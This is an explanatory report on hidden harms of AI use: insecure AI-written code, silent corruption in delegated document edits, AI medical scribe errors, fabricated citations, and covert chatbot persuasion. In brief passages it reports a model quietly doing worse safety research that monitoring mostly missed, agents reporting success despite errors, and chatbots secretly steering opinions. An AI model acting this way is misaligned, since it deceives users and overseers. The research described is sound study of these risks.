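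The same problem affects the security results. Wang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of the vulnerabilities to people, and the share left for AI is smaller than the share the detector might mark as AI by mistake. They found that AI-marked flaws were about as severe as the others, with a median score of 7.0 out of 10 compared with 7.1, but that attackers could reach more of them over a network (86.8% compared with 80.8%). The difference in network access may be real, but the detector may also be partly recognising web code, which is usually reachable over a network whoever wrote it. Web and application code made up 56% of the AI samples in the detector's test set, compared with 26% of the human samples.

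In February 2024, Schreiber and Tippe looked for AI-generated code on GitHub by searching for programmers' comments such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". They ended up with 7,703 files, more than 90% of them credited to ChatGPT. An automated scanner found no security weakness in 87.9% of the files. It flagged 16–18% of the Python files and at most 9% of the JavaScript or TypeScript files.

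Programmers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may check the code more carefully than those who don't, or may be beginners. Some comments could describe a program that uses ChatGPT rather than one ChatGPT wrote, although the researchers checked samples by hand to choose their search terms. They also treated the AI-written part as starting at the comment, so it could include human code further down. The 87.9% may include unsafe files, because scanners look for known dangerous patterns, and code that leaves out a permission check that nobody specified may not contain one.

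### How long the problems stay

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tracked AI-written code after it had entered a project. Most projects record their history with Git, a program that stores each set of changes as a "commit". Some AI tools sign their commits, for example by adding themselves as a co-author. The researchers found 302,600 signed commits in 6,299 projects, ran scanners on the code before and after each one to find new problems, and checked whether those problems remained in the latest version.

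The scanners found 484,366 new problems, and 22.7% of those the researchers could track had survived. That rate covers all kinds of problems, not just security holes. Untidy code that may be hard to maintain accounts for 89.3% of the problems, and security for only 4.7%. Many of the security problems were risky coding habits rather than holes an attacker could use at the time. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 problems of all kinds and found that about 86% were real.

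Problems introduced more than nine months earlier remained in 22.8% of cases, compared with 21.3% for those less than three months old. This suggests that developers remove most problems early, perhaps often by rewriting the file for some other reason, and the rest can stay for a long time. In a Microsoft project, the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot added code that could have let an attacker run commands on the project's database, and the code stayed there for several weeks. The AI agent Devin added a network request with no time limit to another project in December 2024, and the request was still there when the researchers checked.

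Signatures are more reliable than a detector that is wrong 28% of the time, and the researchers confirmed all 99 of the signed commits they could check. But a signature shows only that a tool took part, and a person may have written the faulty line in a commit that Claude co-signed. Names can also mislead, because people enter their own Git details and some programmers are called Claude or Devin, a problem that *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) warns about. The largest gap is AI-written code that nobody signed. Liu and colleagues did not compare their results with human code because any collection of unsigned commits would include some of this AI-written code.

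*SWE-chat* (2026) attempts that comparison with data from people who use coding agents. A scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in "vibe-coded" commits, where people leave the coding to the AI, compared with 0.12 in human-only commits and 0.15 in collaborative ones. If these figures are right, working closely with an AI adds little risk, while leaving it to work alone adds a lot. But people may vibe-code different kinds of software, such as quick web apps, that offer more chances for these flaws.

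### Tracing a published flaw back to an AI tool

Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar starts with flaws that somebody has already found in real software, which avoids most of a scanner's false alarms. It works backwards from each one:

1. **Collect the published vulnerabilities.** The team downloads security advisories, which are public notices about flaws, from the CVE catalogue and similar databases.
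2. **Find the fix.** The software looks for the commit that repaired the flaw.
3. **Trace the faulty line.** A Git command called "blame" lists the commit that last changed each line. Running it on the version before the fix should reveal who introduced the flaw.
4. **Look for an AI signature.** This can be a co-author tag, a bot's email address or a marker in the commit message. The radar recognises 40 tools and ignores bots that do routine maintenance.
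5. **Verify the cause.** An AI model studies the fix to understand the flaw, then judges whether the signed commit introduced it or only touched the same file.

In one confirmed case, a program called MyTube contained code written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let people who had not logged in gain administrator rights by registering a passkey.

Cases can drop out at every step. Many flaws never get an advisory, and only 24% of the advisories come with a fix that the radar can use. A missing check is difficult to trace because the fix may only add lines, leaving no faulty line to trace back. Git may also identify the wrong commit if someone has reformatted a line since it was written. The AI model in the last step should catch some of these mistakes, but the team acknowledges that it can misjudge borderline cases.

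By 20 March 2026, the radar had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories. The latest total on Georgia Tech's dashboard, which runs to 24 March, is 78 cases among 46,831 advisories. Of the 78 cases, 43 are high-risk or critical.

The radar's figure of 0.17% likely understates the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes. Zhao, the project's founder, told The Register that Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*). He does not find it credible that AI-written code is "orders of magnitude safer" than human code, as such a low share would imply, and he attributes the number to "detection blind spots".

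He is probably right about the blind spots, but they may not explain the whole gap. If the team counted only the roughly 11,200 advisories with a known fix, the AI share would be 0.7%. Human-written flaws can also stay hidden for years, so many of this year's advisories must concern code written before AI tools were common. AI's share would therefore be low for now even if its code were as insecure as human-written code.

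Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or about 400 to 700 cases. His main example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that relies heavily on vibe coding. He told Infosecurity Magazine that it has more than 300 advisories, but that his team can confirm only about 20 cases because its developers have removed most of the AI signatures. If AI introduced all of OpenClaw's flaws, the radar is missing at least 14 out of 15. Most projects are unlike OpenClaw, though, so the five-to-ten range is only an informed guess. OpenClaw also accounts for about a quarter of the confirmed cases, so the total depends a good deal on how closely people examine one program.

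The radar counts flaws but doesn't record how many of them attackers exploited or how many people were harmed. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Zhao says that the vulnerabilities "lead to breaches", but some may have been fixed before they hurt anyone. He still has good reason to worry about repeated mistakes, because if millions of programmers use the same models, an attacker who finds one flaw can search thousands of other projects for copies. Wang and colleagues also report nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects.

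### Why tools that sign their work look worse

Claude Code was involved in 27 of the 35 cases from March, and Copilot in four. Zhao says this is mostly because Claude Code always leaves a signature, while the suggestions Copilot makes as a programmer types leave no trace.

Suppose two tools each introduce 100 vulnerabilities that end up in advisories. One signs 95% of its work and the other signs 5%. If every other step works perfectly, the radar will find 95 flaws from the first tool and 5 from the second, although the tools are equally dangerous. A company could improve its tool's score by removing the signatures, which would make the flaws harder to trace without preventing any.

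Dividing flaws by signed commits removes much of this bias. Liu and colleagues found 0.103 security problems per signed commit for Claude and 0.045 for Copilot. The gap is much smaller than 27 to 4, but this measure still doesn't rank the tools fairly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tools' users and tasks may differ, and an agent that writes a whole feature in one commit has more chances to make a mistake than an assistant that changes three lines.

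### AI as a finder and repairer of flaws

People wrote insecure code long before AI tools existed, and AI can help fix it. The signed commits that Liu and colleagues studied introduced about 1.5 security problems for every one they fixed. In *SWE-chat*, people working without AI also introduced more flaws than they fixed. Wang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of AI's overall effect. In one part of their paper, AI accounts for a larger share of the vulnerabilities introduced than of those fixed in every language, while in another its share of the fixes is usually larger.

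AI systems can also search for flaws that nobody has reported. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) used a team of AI agents to audit the code of real vibe-coded applications. The researchers then removed duplicate findings and checked the rest. Owners could run a similar audit before putting their applications online. But agents auditing the invoice page would have to work out that customers should see only their own invoices, because nobody wrote that rule down.

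AI can also help repair insecure code. Liu and colleagues describe how Copilot added a risky way of running system commands to the program hysteria2, which a developer later removed with Copilot's help. Wang and colleagues found that AI's share of fixes grew faster in 2025 than its share of new vulnerabilities, but this finding depends on the same unreliable detector.

### When more reported flaws mean less risk

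Better searching for flaws makes software safer but increases the number of published vulnerabilities. Suppose a group of programs contains 1,000 hidden flaws and developers add 100 more at the start of each year. In the first year, people find and fix 5% of the flaws. AI tools then raise that share to 40%.

| Year | Hidden flaws before the search | Found, fixed and published | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
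| 1 | 1,100 | 55 | 1,045 |
| 2 | 1,145 | 458 | 687 |
| 3 | 787 | 315 | 472 |

In the second year, the published count rises more than eightfold, while the number of hidden flaws falls by about a third. Someone who saw only the advisories would think the programs had become much more dangerous. In the third year, the count falls because there are fewer flaws left to find.

The risk falls only if users install the fixes. Publishing an advisory also shows attackers where to look, so a shop that never updates its software may be in more danger afterwards. Attackers can also use AI to search for flaws, but the table is based on the assumption that defenders always find them first.

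The radar's count rose from 6 cases in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in the first 20 days of March. Zhao expects it to keep growing as people write more code with AI, and The Register cites an estimate that Claude Code added over 30 billion lines to public projects in 90 days. More code would produce more flaws even if each line were safer. People may also be searching harder for flaws, particularly in prominent programs like OpenClaw, and the radar does not measure this effort.

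## Unnoticed errors in work delegated to AI

The owner of an insecure invoice page may never have read its code. People hand over many other jobs to AI in the same way, such as sorting a year's expenses, updating a price list or writing up a meeting. Work is delegated when a user gives a task to an AI system and accepts the result without checking every step.

Someone working through a problem with a chatbot reads each reply before asking for the next, and may notice errors. An agent doing the whole job may open a dozen files and make forty changes, but the user normally sees only the finished product and a message that the work is complete. That message is weak evidence that the work is correct. The agent can fix errors it notices, but if it dropped three rows from a spreadsheet without noticing, it will tend to report success anyway. The user could check every row, but that would take up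 the time they hoped to save.

### One edit and its reversal

Damage to a document is hard to measure without a correct version to compare it with. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) avoided this problem by asking AI models to make a change and then undo it. If a model does both perfectly, the final document matches the original, so any difference is damage. Their employer, Microsoft, later described their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, as a stress test.

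One cycle works like this:

1. The researchers start with a real document, such as the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation.
2. They give the model the ledger, along with some irrelevant files such as the organisation's reimbursement policy, and tell it to split the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense.
3. In a new session, with no record of the previous one, they give the model those files and tell it to merge them into a single ledger in date order.
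4. A program extracts the contents of the old and new ledgers and scores how closely they match, from 0 to 100%.

Suppose the ledger lists a $480 train fare, and the model writes $48 when it creates the travel file. The merged ledger will also show $48, so the score will fall even though nobody worked out in advance what a correct travel file looks like. A real user would stop after the second step, with a neat travel file and no reason to compare it with the ledger.

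The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each of 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, subtitles and music notation. The recipe program ignores a change from 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms, but heavily penalises a change to 800 grams.

A model could earn a perfect score by returning every document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had an AI judge classify 12,409 steps, and it found at least a partial attempt at the task in about 94% of them. Most low scores therefore came from models that tried to do the work and got it wrong.

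### What 19 models did to the documents

Each test chained ten cycles, or 20 interactions, and each cycle began with whatever document the last one had produced. All 19 models did some damage. These are the average scores for four of them:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
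| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |

The last three, the best in the test, corrupted about 25% of the content on average, compared with 50% for all 19 models. The models did much better on Python code, where 17 of them scored at least 98% after 20 interactions, and Microsoft puts the average loss there at under 1%. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 domains.

The scores are weighted by what matters in each kind of document, so one wrong quantity can lower a score by far more than its share of the text. A 25% loss therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

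The damage was also uneven. For each of the three best models, more than 80% of the loss came from cycles where the score dropped by at least ten points. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 20 interactions without such a drop in 62% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 45%. Someone who delegated a few tasks, checked them carefully and found nothing wrong could easily conclude that the model's work didn't need checking.

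Better models may also make errors that are harder to see. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. A user may notice that a ledger looks short when half its entries are missing, but a wrong train fare doesn't change the number or order of the lines.

Asking another AI system to check the work would be of limited help. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare documents from before and after a cycle and rate how similar their meanings were. When the two documents were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the detailed scores. AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly when they still looked much like the originals.

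Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words) over 20 interactions, but only 60% of documents ten times as long. Removing the irrelevant files raised its usual score from 71.5% to 77.8%. In a test extended to 100 interactions, its score fell below 60% and was still dropping.

These errors, which Laban and colleagues describe as compounding, accumulate, but the losses slow down over successive cycles. If every cycle had destroyed the same share of the document as the first, GPT-5.4 would have finished the ten cycles at about 56% instead of 71.5%. Multiplying the loss from one edit by the number of edits in a year would therefore exaggerate the damage.

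### How far this applies to an office

Microsoft stressed extra checks in a later note. But according to the paper, real documents are often longer than those in the test, and real users give vaguer instructions, both of which should make the damage worse. How far the checks offset this will vary from office to office.

When Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models basic tools to read and write files and run code, the models' scores fell by an average of six points, although GPT-5.4's fell by only about three. But the benchmark leaves out tasks that a short program could do by itself, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and tools help most with those. An agent built specifically for bookkeeping would probably do better.

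Half of the interactions in the test undo edits made in the other half, which people rarely ask for. The score for each cycle can't show whether damage happened during the edit or its reversal. It measures how well the content survives, but gives little information about the quality of the edited version. A poor edit that is easy to reverse can therefore get full marks. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the instruction.

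The study's most important limitation for unseen harm is that it involved no users. Laban and colleagues call the corruption silent, but they didn't test whether a bookkeeper would have noticed it. A drop of 30 points in one cycle could come from a scrambled file that anyone would reject, or from a column of plausible but wrong numbers.

### Newer models and ordinary office files

Scores on DELEGATE-52 rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later. The newest models tested date from about March 2026, so the models people use now would probably do better.

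*WordEval* (2026) tested some later models on editing Microsoft Word files. Claude Opus 5 failed 83 of the tasks. In 24 of these it produced no document, which a user would hardly miss. In the other 59 it produced a file that opened normally but contained an error. Most often, the file included what the user had asked for but with the wrong setting, such as the wrong style of footnote numbering. In only five of the 59 files were the errors mainly changes in the wrong place or changes nobody had requested, which are closest to the damage in DELEGATE-52.

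Other models failed more visibly. Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no document in 41.7% of all its cases. That is a much worse record, but a missing file wastes a few minutes of the user's time, whereas a contract with misnumbered footnotes may go out to a client. As models improve, the obvious failures may disappear sooner than the subtle ones.

Agents can also cause subtle damage in parts of a file that the user doesn't look at. *DocOps* (2026) found that agents often made edits that looked plausible on their own but broke something elsewhere in the file, such as a formula, a hidden sheet or a rule that limits what people can type into a cell. If an agent replaces a formula with its current value, the spreadsheet looks the same until someone enters a new price, perhaps months later, and the total doesn't change. The agents in this test read their files back, but this general check often missed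 the specific detail that mattered.

### Failures that an agent's own alarms missed

Tests like these use tasks with known answers. Records from working systems are more realistic, but they contain only the failures that somebody eventually found.

The most detailed account, *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), is by an independent researcher. It describes a personal assistant built from AI models that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner the results by message. The assistant had 4,286 automated tests and another 827 checks on how it was running. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automated indicator showed normal operation. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

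Most of the causes were ordinary software faults, but in four of the incidents an AI model turned an internal error into a false report. In one, a bug saved an error page in place of the day's news. The model that wrote the digest then produced a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and sent it as a routine update. An older program would probably have sent a blank page or the error message, and the owner would have seen that something had broken.

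A person reading the output caught about 70% of these failures, and the automated tests caught almost none. The low figure for the tests was almost inevitable, because Wu included only incidents that had got past the automated indicators. The 70% is a share of the failures that came to light, so it can't show how likely a person is to notice one. The system had been running for only about three months, so the count leaves out any failure that stays hidden for longer. The person reading the output had also built the system, and Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude and without independent reviewers.

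*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collects 50 incidents, of which 36 are public cases that readers can verify and the rest are composites. Nineteen of the 36 (53%) raised no alert and were found only through a complaint, an audit or someone's review, typically weeks or months later. One category counts as silent by definition, which raises the overall share. The reviewer who checked the labels had written one of the papers that the study cites. Bajaj also wrongly treats the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, in use since 1999, as an AI system.

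Even if every case were labeled correctly, the 53% figure would describe only public cases. The true share of silent failures could be higher, because the least noticeable ones never become public, or lower, because working alarms often stop failures before they become public.

In all of these examples, the AI system was apparently trying to do the job. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitoring had mostly missed this. The drop in quality was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

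### The Deloitte report

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had bought from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed the system that penalizes people on unemployment benefits who miss their obligations. It cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that a report Deloitte had written for a government department credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field, and he told the press. In October, the department published a corrected version disclosing that Deloitte had used GPT-4o for part of the work, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. Deloitte did not publicly say that AI had caused the errors, though invented references are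 a familiar sign of AI use.

Neither the firm that wrote the report nor the department that paid for it noticed the errors, though both had reason to check. Rudge, who had no role in the project, found them because he happened to know the people it cited. As with court citations, a misdescribed real source would have been harder to spot than a fabricated one.

The department said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. If so, the errors probably did little direct harm to people on benefits. But readers had relied on the footnotes as evidence that someone had done the research, when some of the footnotes had no research behind them.

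### Notes that a doctor signs

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical note. The doctor is supposed to read the note and correct it before signing. An error the doctor misses may matter most to a different doctor who reads the note a year later and wasn't at the consultation.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation* (Tierney et al., 2024) describes a large California medical group's use of an AI scribe. Reviewers gave a sample of 35 AI-written documents an average score of 48 out of 50, but they also found some serious mistakes. In one case, a doctor had talked about scheduling a prostate examination, and the scribe recorded that it had taken place. In another, a patient had problems with their hands, feet and mouth, and the scribe recorded hand, foot and mouth disease, a viral infection.

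The first of these errors could do harm that nobody would trace back to it. The next doctor reads in the record that the patient has had the examination and doesn't order one. If a cancer appears later, it will look from the record as if someone checked for it and found nothing.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare AI-written notes with the transcripts, sentence by sentence. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% were invented, and the notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The researchers classed 44% of the inventions as major, meaning that they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If inventions occurred at random, just over a third of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one.

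These experiments tested several versions of a system, some of them deliberately unrefined, and the researchers later brought the rate of major errors below what earlier studies had reported for notes written by people. The doctors also had a transcript and the time to read it. A doctor signing twenty notes at the end of the day works mostly from memory, which should be enough to catch a wrong diagnosis but may not be enough to catch a wrong dose for a drug the patient mentioned in passing.

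Some systems have made a later audit impossible. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that Nabla, which sells an AI medical scribe, erased the original audio for data safety reasons. There are good privacy arguments for this, but without the recording nobody can compare the note with what the patient said.

### What spot checks can and cannot catch

People who can't check everything usually check a sample. If they choose the items at random and recognise every error they look at, their chance of finding at least one is:

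chance = 1 − (1 − share checked)^(number of errors)

Suppose an AI system has sorted 2,000 expenses and put ten of them in the wrong category. Someone who checks a random 5%, or 100 expenses, will find at least one of the errors about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The chance falls if there are fewer errors, or if the person checking recognises only some of them:

| Share checked | One error | Ten errors | Ten errors, of which the checker would recognise half on sight |
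|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 22% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 40% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | 74% |

If accounts prepared by an AI contain up to ten errors, a user who corrects one and sends them off may still be sending up to nine. Finding an error is useful mainly as a warning to check the rest of the work.

People also rarely choose what to check at random, and tend to read the first page or the part they know best. This matters because the damage in DELEGATE-52 came mostly in large, occasional failures. If all ten errors are next to each other, someone who reads one continuous 5% of the document has little more than a 5% chance of seeing any of them. Checking the same number of items from across the whole document would keep the chance at about 40%.

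Checking a sample of the finished document can't reveal what the AI left out. If an AI has transferred expenses from a ledger to new files, for example, the user has to pick entries from the ledger and look for them in the files to catch a missing expense. Catching an expense the AI invented requires checking from the new files back to the ledger.

Some work allows quick checks that cover every item. The totals of the category files should add up to the total of the ledger, and the number of entries should be the same. These checks would catch the $48 train fare however long the ledger was. They wouldn't catch a train fare filed under office supplies, since the totals would still agree. A medical note or a consultant's report has no equivalent total to check.

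Spot checks are much better for estimating how often an AI system makes mistakes than for finding a particular mistake. If a hospital compared a random 5% of its AI-written notes with the recordings, it would soon learn whether one note in three or one in a hundred contained invented details. But it would have only a one in twenty chance of checking a particular note, such as one that recorded an examination nobody did.

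## Whether slow, covert persuasion changes opinions

Spot checks work when a checker can identify a sentence as wrong. A chatbot could change a user's opinions without writing one. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot every day about her budget, her job and the news, and it occasionally adds a remark in favour of some policy. Each remark fits the conversation, and none changes her mind by itself. The worry is that two years later she holds a different view, believes she reached it on her own, and could not find any one conversation that changed her mind.

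Slow, covert persuasion can change opinions only if a chatbot raises the topic often enough, its remarks have some effect, and enough of that effect lasts for the next remark to build on.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued back

Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion with their own chatbot. They paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks, so that the voters would get used to it and come to trust it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks.

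Two of the groups kept the ordinary chatbot. The third, with 1,422 people, got a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where UBI fitted the conversation. At the end, one of the groups with the ordinary chatbot had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

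The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money. They measured attitudes in standard deviations, which reflect how widely people's answers vary. They also calculated how many people would have switched sides in a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month.

| | Shift in attitude | Shift in the imaginary vote |
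|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point (range −1.6 to 3.7) |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points (range 16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert chatbot moved participants by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the overt one moved them by 0.49. Given the statistical uncertainty, the covert chatbot may have changed anywhere from zero to nearly four in every hundred votes.

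### How often UBI came up and who noticed

People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot mentioned UBI in roughly two of them (3.4%). Four in ten people never encountered a mention. After five weeks, only a third had encountered one, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching the same number of people without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

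The rarity of the arguments explains only part of the small effect. Among people who received an argument for the assigned side, the estimated shift was about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the shift after the overt conversation.

Participants who had the persuasive chatbot agreed slightly more than those who had the ordinary one that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. A company that watched only its usage figures would probably not have noticed a difference, and most users never get a survey asking whether their chatbot is trying to persuade them.

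### Whether the small steps added up

The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over the eight weeks. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for UBI had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, and they were no more persuaded. But if every persuasive conversation had the same effect, one more would have added about 0.03 standard deviations, which the comparison was too imprecise to detect.

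The effect may also have faded between mentions. It was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one in the week before. These people were not randomly selected, so the pattern is only suggestive. Nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the study ended, which would have measured fading directly, but they dropped it because the effect was so small.

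### How AI can beat champion debaters and still hardly move anyone

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the latest version of a study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reports much larger effects. AI systems and human persuaders tried to persuade people of positions on ten UK policies in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved people about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers.

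The AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it gave. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

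A covert chatbot can't deliver that much information. In a typical conversation where UBI came up, Velez and colleagues' chatbot wrote 54 words about it, so the average participant read roughly 120 words about UBI in eight weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI wrote each participant about 1,800 words in 15 minutes, and the researchers paid participants to read them.

The number of words about UBI probably doesn't fully explain the difference, though. The overt conversation had ten times the effect of the covert persuasion, but it typically contained 212 words in sentences that named the policy, less than twice the covert total. The true gap in quantity is wider, because some of its other sentences must also have been about UBI. But people in the overt conversation also had to think about UBI for several minutes and respond, and they gave their opinions immediately afterwards.

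### How long the effects last

Even the large effects shrink over time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that about a third of the shift remained when a team led by Lin recontacted voters some weeks after they had talked to a chatbot.

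In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI had also been much better than canvassers at getting people to donate to Save the Children, but when the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect.

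Velez and colleagues measured how much the effect on opinions faded over time in a pilot for their main experiment. For about a week, they had the chatbot argue that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up, and they paid participants to bring it up. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced chatbot. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 by about nine weeks.

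The long-term effect of slow persuasion depends on how much of each shift in opinion lasts. Suppose a covert chatbot shifts opinion by 1 point every eight weeks. If each shift disappears before the next one arrives, the total never exceeds 1 point. But if a seventh of each shift is permanent, as the longest follow-up might suggest, the permanent part grows by about 0.9 points a year, or about 9 points in ten years. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that any of the shift is permanent, or that the fiftieth mention of an argument works as well as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

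### Correcting a false belief

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects.

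The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened and had a second chatbot rebut the false claims one by one. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

It is encouraging that such beliefs can be corrected, but the correction depended on conditions that covert persuasion removes. The researchers knew who had been misled and which claims were false, and they corrected those claims within minutes. A user who doesn't know that a chatbot has been steering her has no reason to look for a rebuttal. Because the correction came so quickly, the experiment also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

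People's ratings of the chatbot were a poor guide to whether it was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and counted only the conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, the debunking chatbot got better ratings.

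Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. In some conversations it ended up arguing against the conspiracy theory. In others it still misled people by selecting true facts and leaving out context, and a fact-checker would find it hard to fault those statements. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied.

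### How far the reassuring result extends

Velez and colleagues meant UBI to be an easy case for persuasion, and they expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would normally have.

Other features of the experiment may have led it to underestimate the effect. The participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. The chatbot ran by default on DeepSeek V3.2, and only 28% of participants ever switched to the more persuasive Claude Sonnet 5. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found Claude the most persuasive of the models it tested and Grok the least. A determined company could train a model to persuade, whereas this experiment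 only added a paragraph to the chatbot's instructions. The chatbot also always argued against the user's position, so the experiment does not cover chatbots that reinforce what users already believe.

The biggest gap concerns topics that users raise themselves. When participants in the pilot brought up social media, covertly slanted answers moved their opinions five times as far as the passing remarks about UBI did. The comparison is imperfect because the issues differed and the researchers paid for the discussion. Still, people who ask a question want to read the answer, and a slanted answer doesn't look out of place.

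Such questions are rare in politics. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, elections and voting made up 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%. The broader category of politics, policy and social issues accounted for 5.75%. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, but the share of conversations that were political rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May.

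A small share of conversations can still involve many people. In a Pew survey in October 2026, 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters were asking chatbots for help choosing a candidate. But Velez and colleagues suspect that people who raise politics with chatbots are mostly the politically engaged, who are the hardest to persuade.

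Outside auditors could catch a slant that appears in every user's answers. But CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, notes that audits typically ignore how chatbots tailor answers to each user's earlier conversations. An auditor with a new account could miss a chatbot that argues different sides to different people. The Princeton researchers instead had 160 people ask ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts, with its memory switched on and then off.

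### What a 1-point shift could do

Velez and colleagues' chatbot pushed supporters and opponents of UBI in opposite directions, so its effects on the overall vote would largely cancel out. A company that wanted to win a vote would push everyone the same way, and could only convert people who didn't already agree:

votes changed = voters × share who use the chatbot × share not yet in favour × shift

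In an election with 100 million voters, where half use the chatbot and half of those users are not yet in favour, a 1-point shift would change 100,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 250,000 votes. Because each vote moves from one side to the other, the gap between the sides would change by 500,000 votes, or half a percentage point, which would decide only a very close election. With the range around the 1-point estimate, the result could be anything from 400,000 votes lost to 925,000 gained. Among a billion users, half of them not yet in favour, a 1-point shift would change the minds of 5 million people, none of whom could show that the chatbot was responsible.

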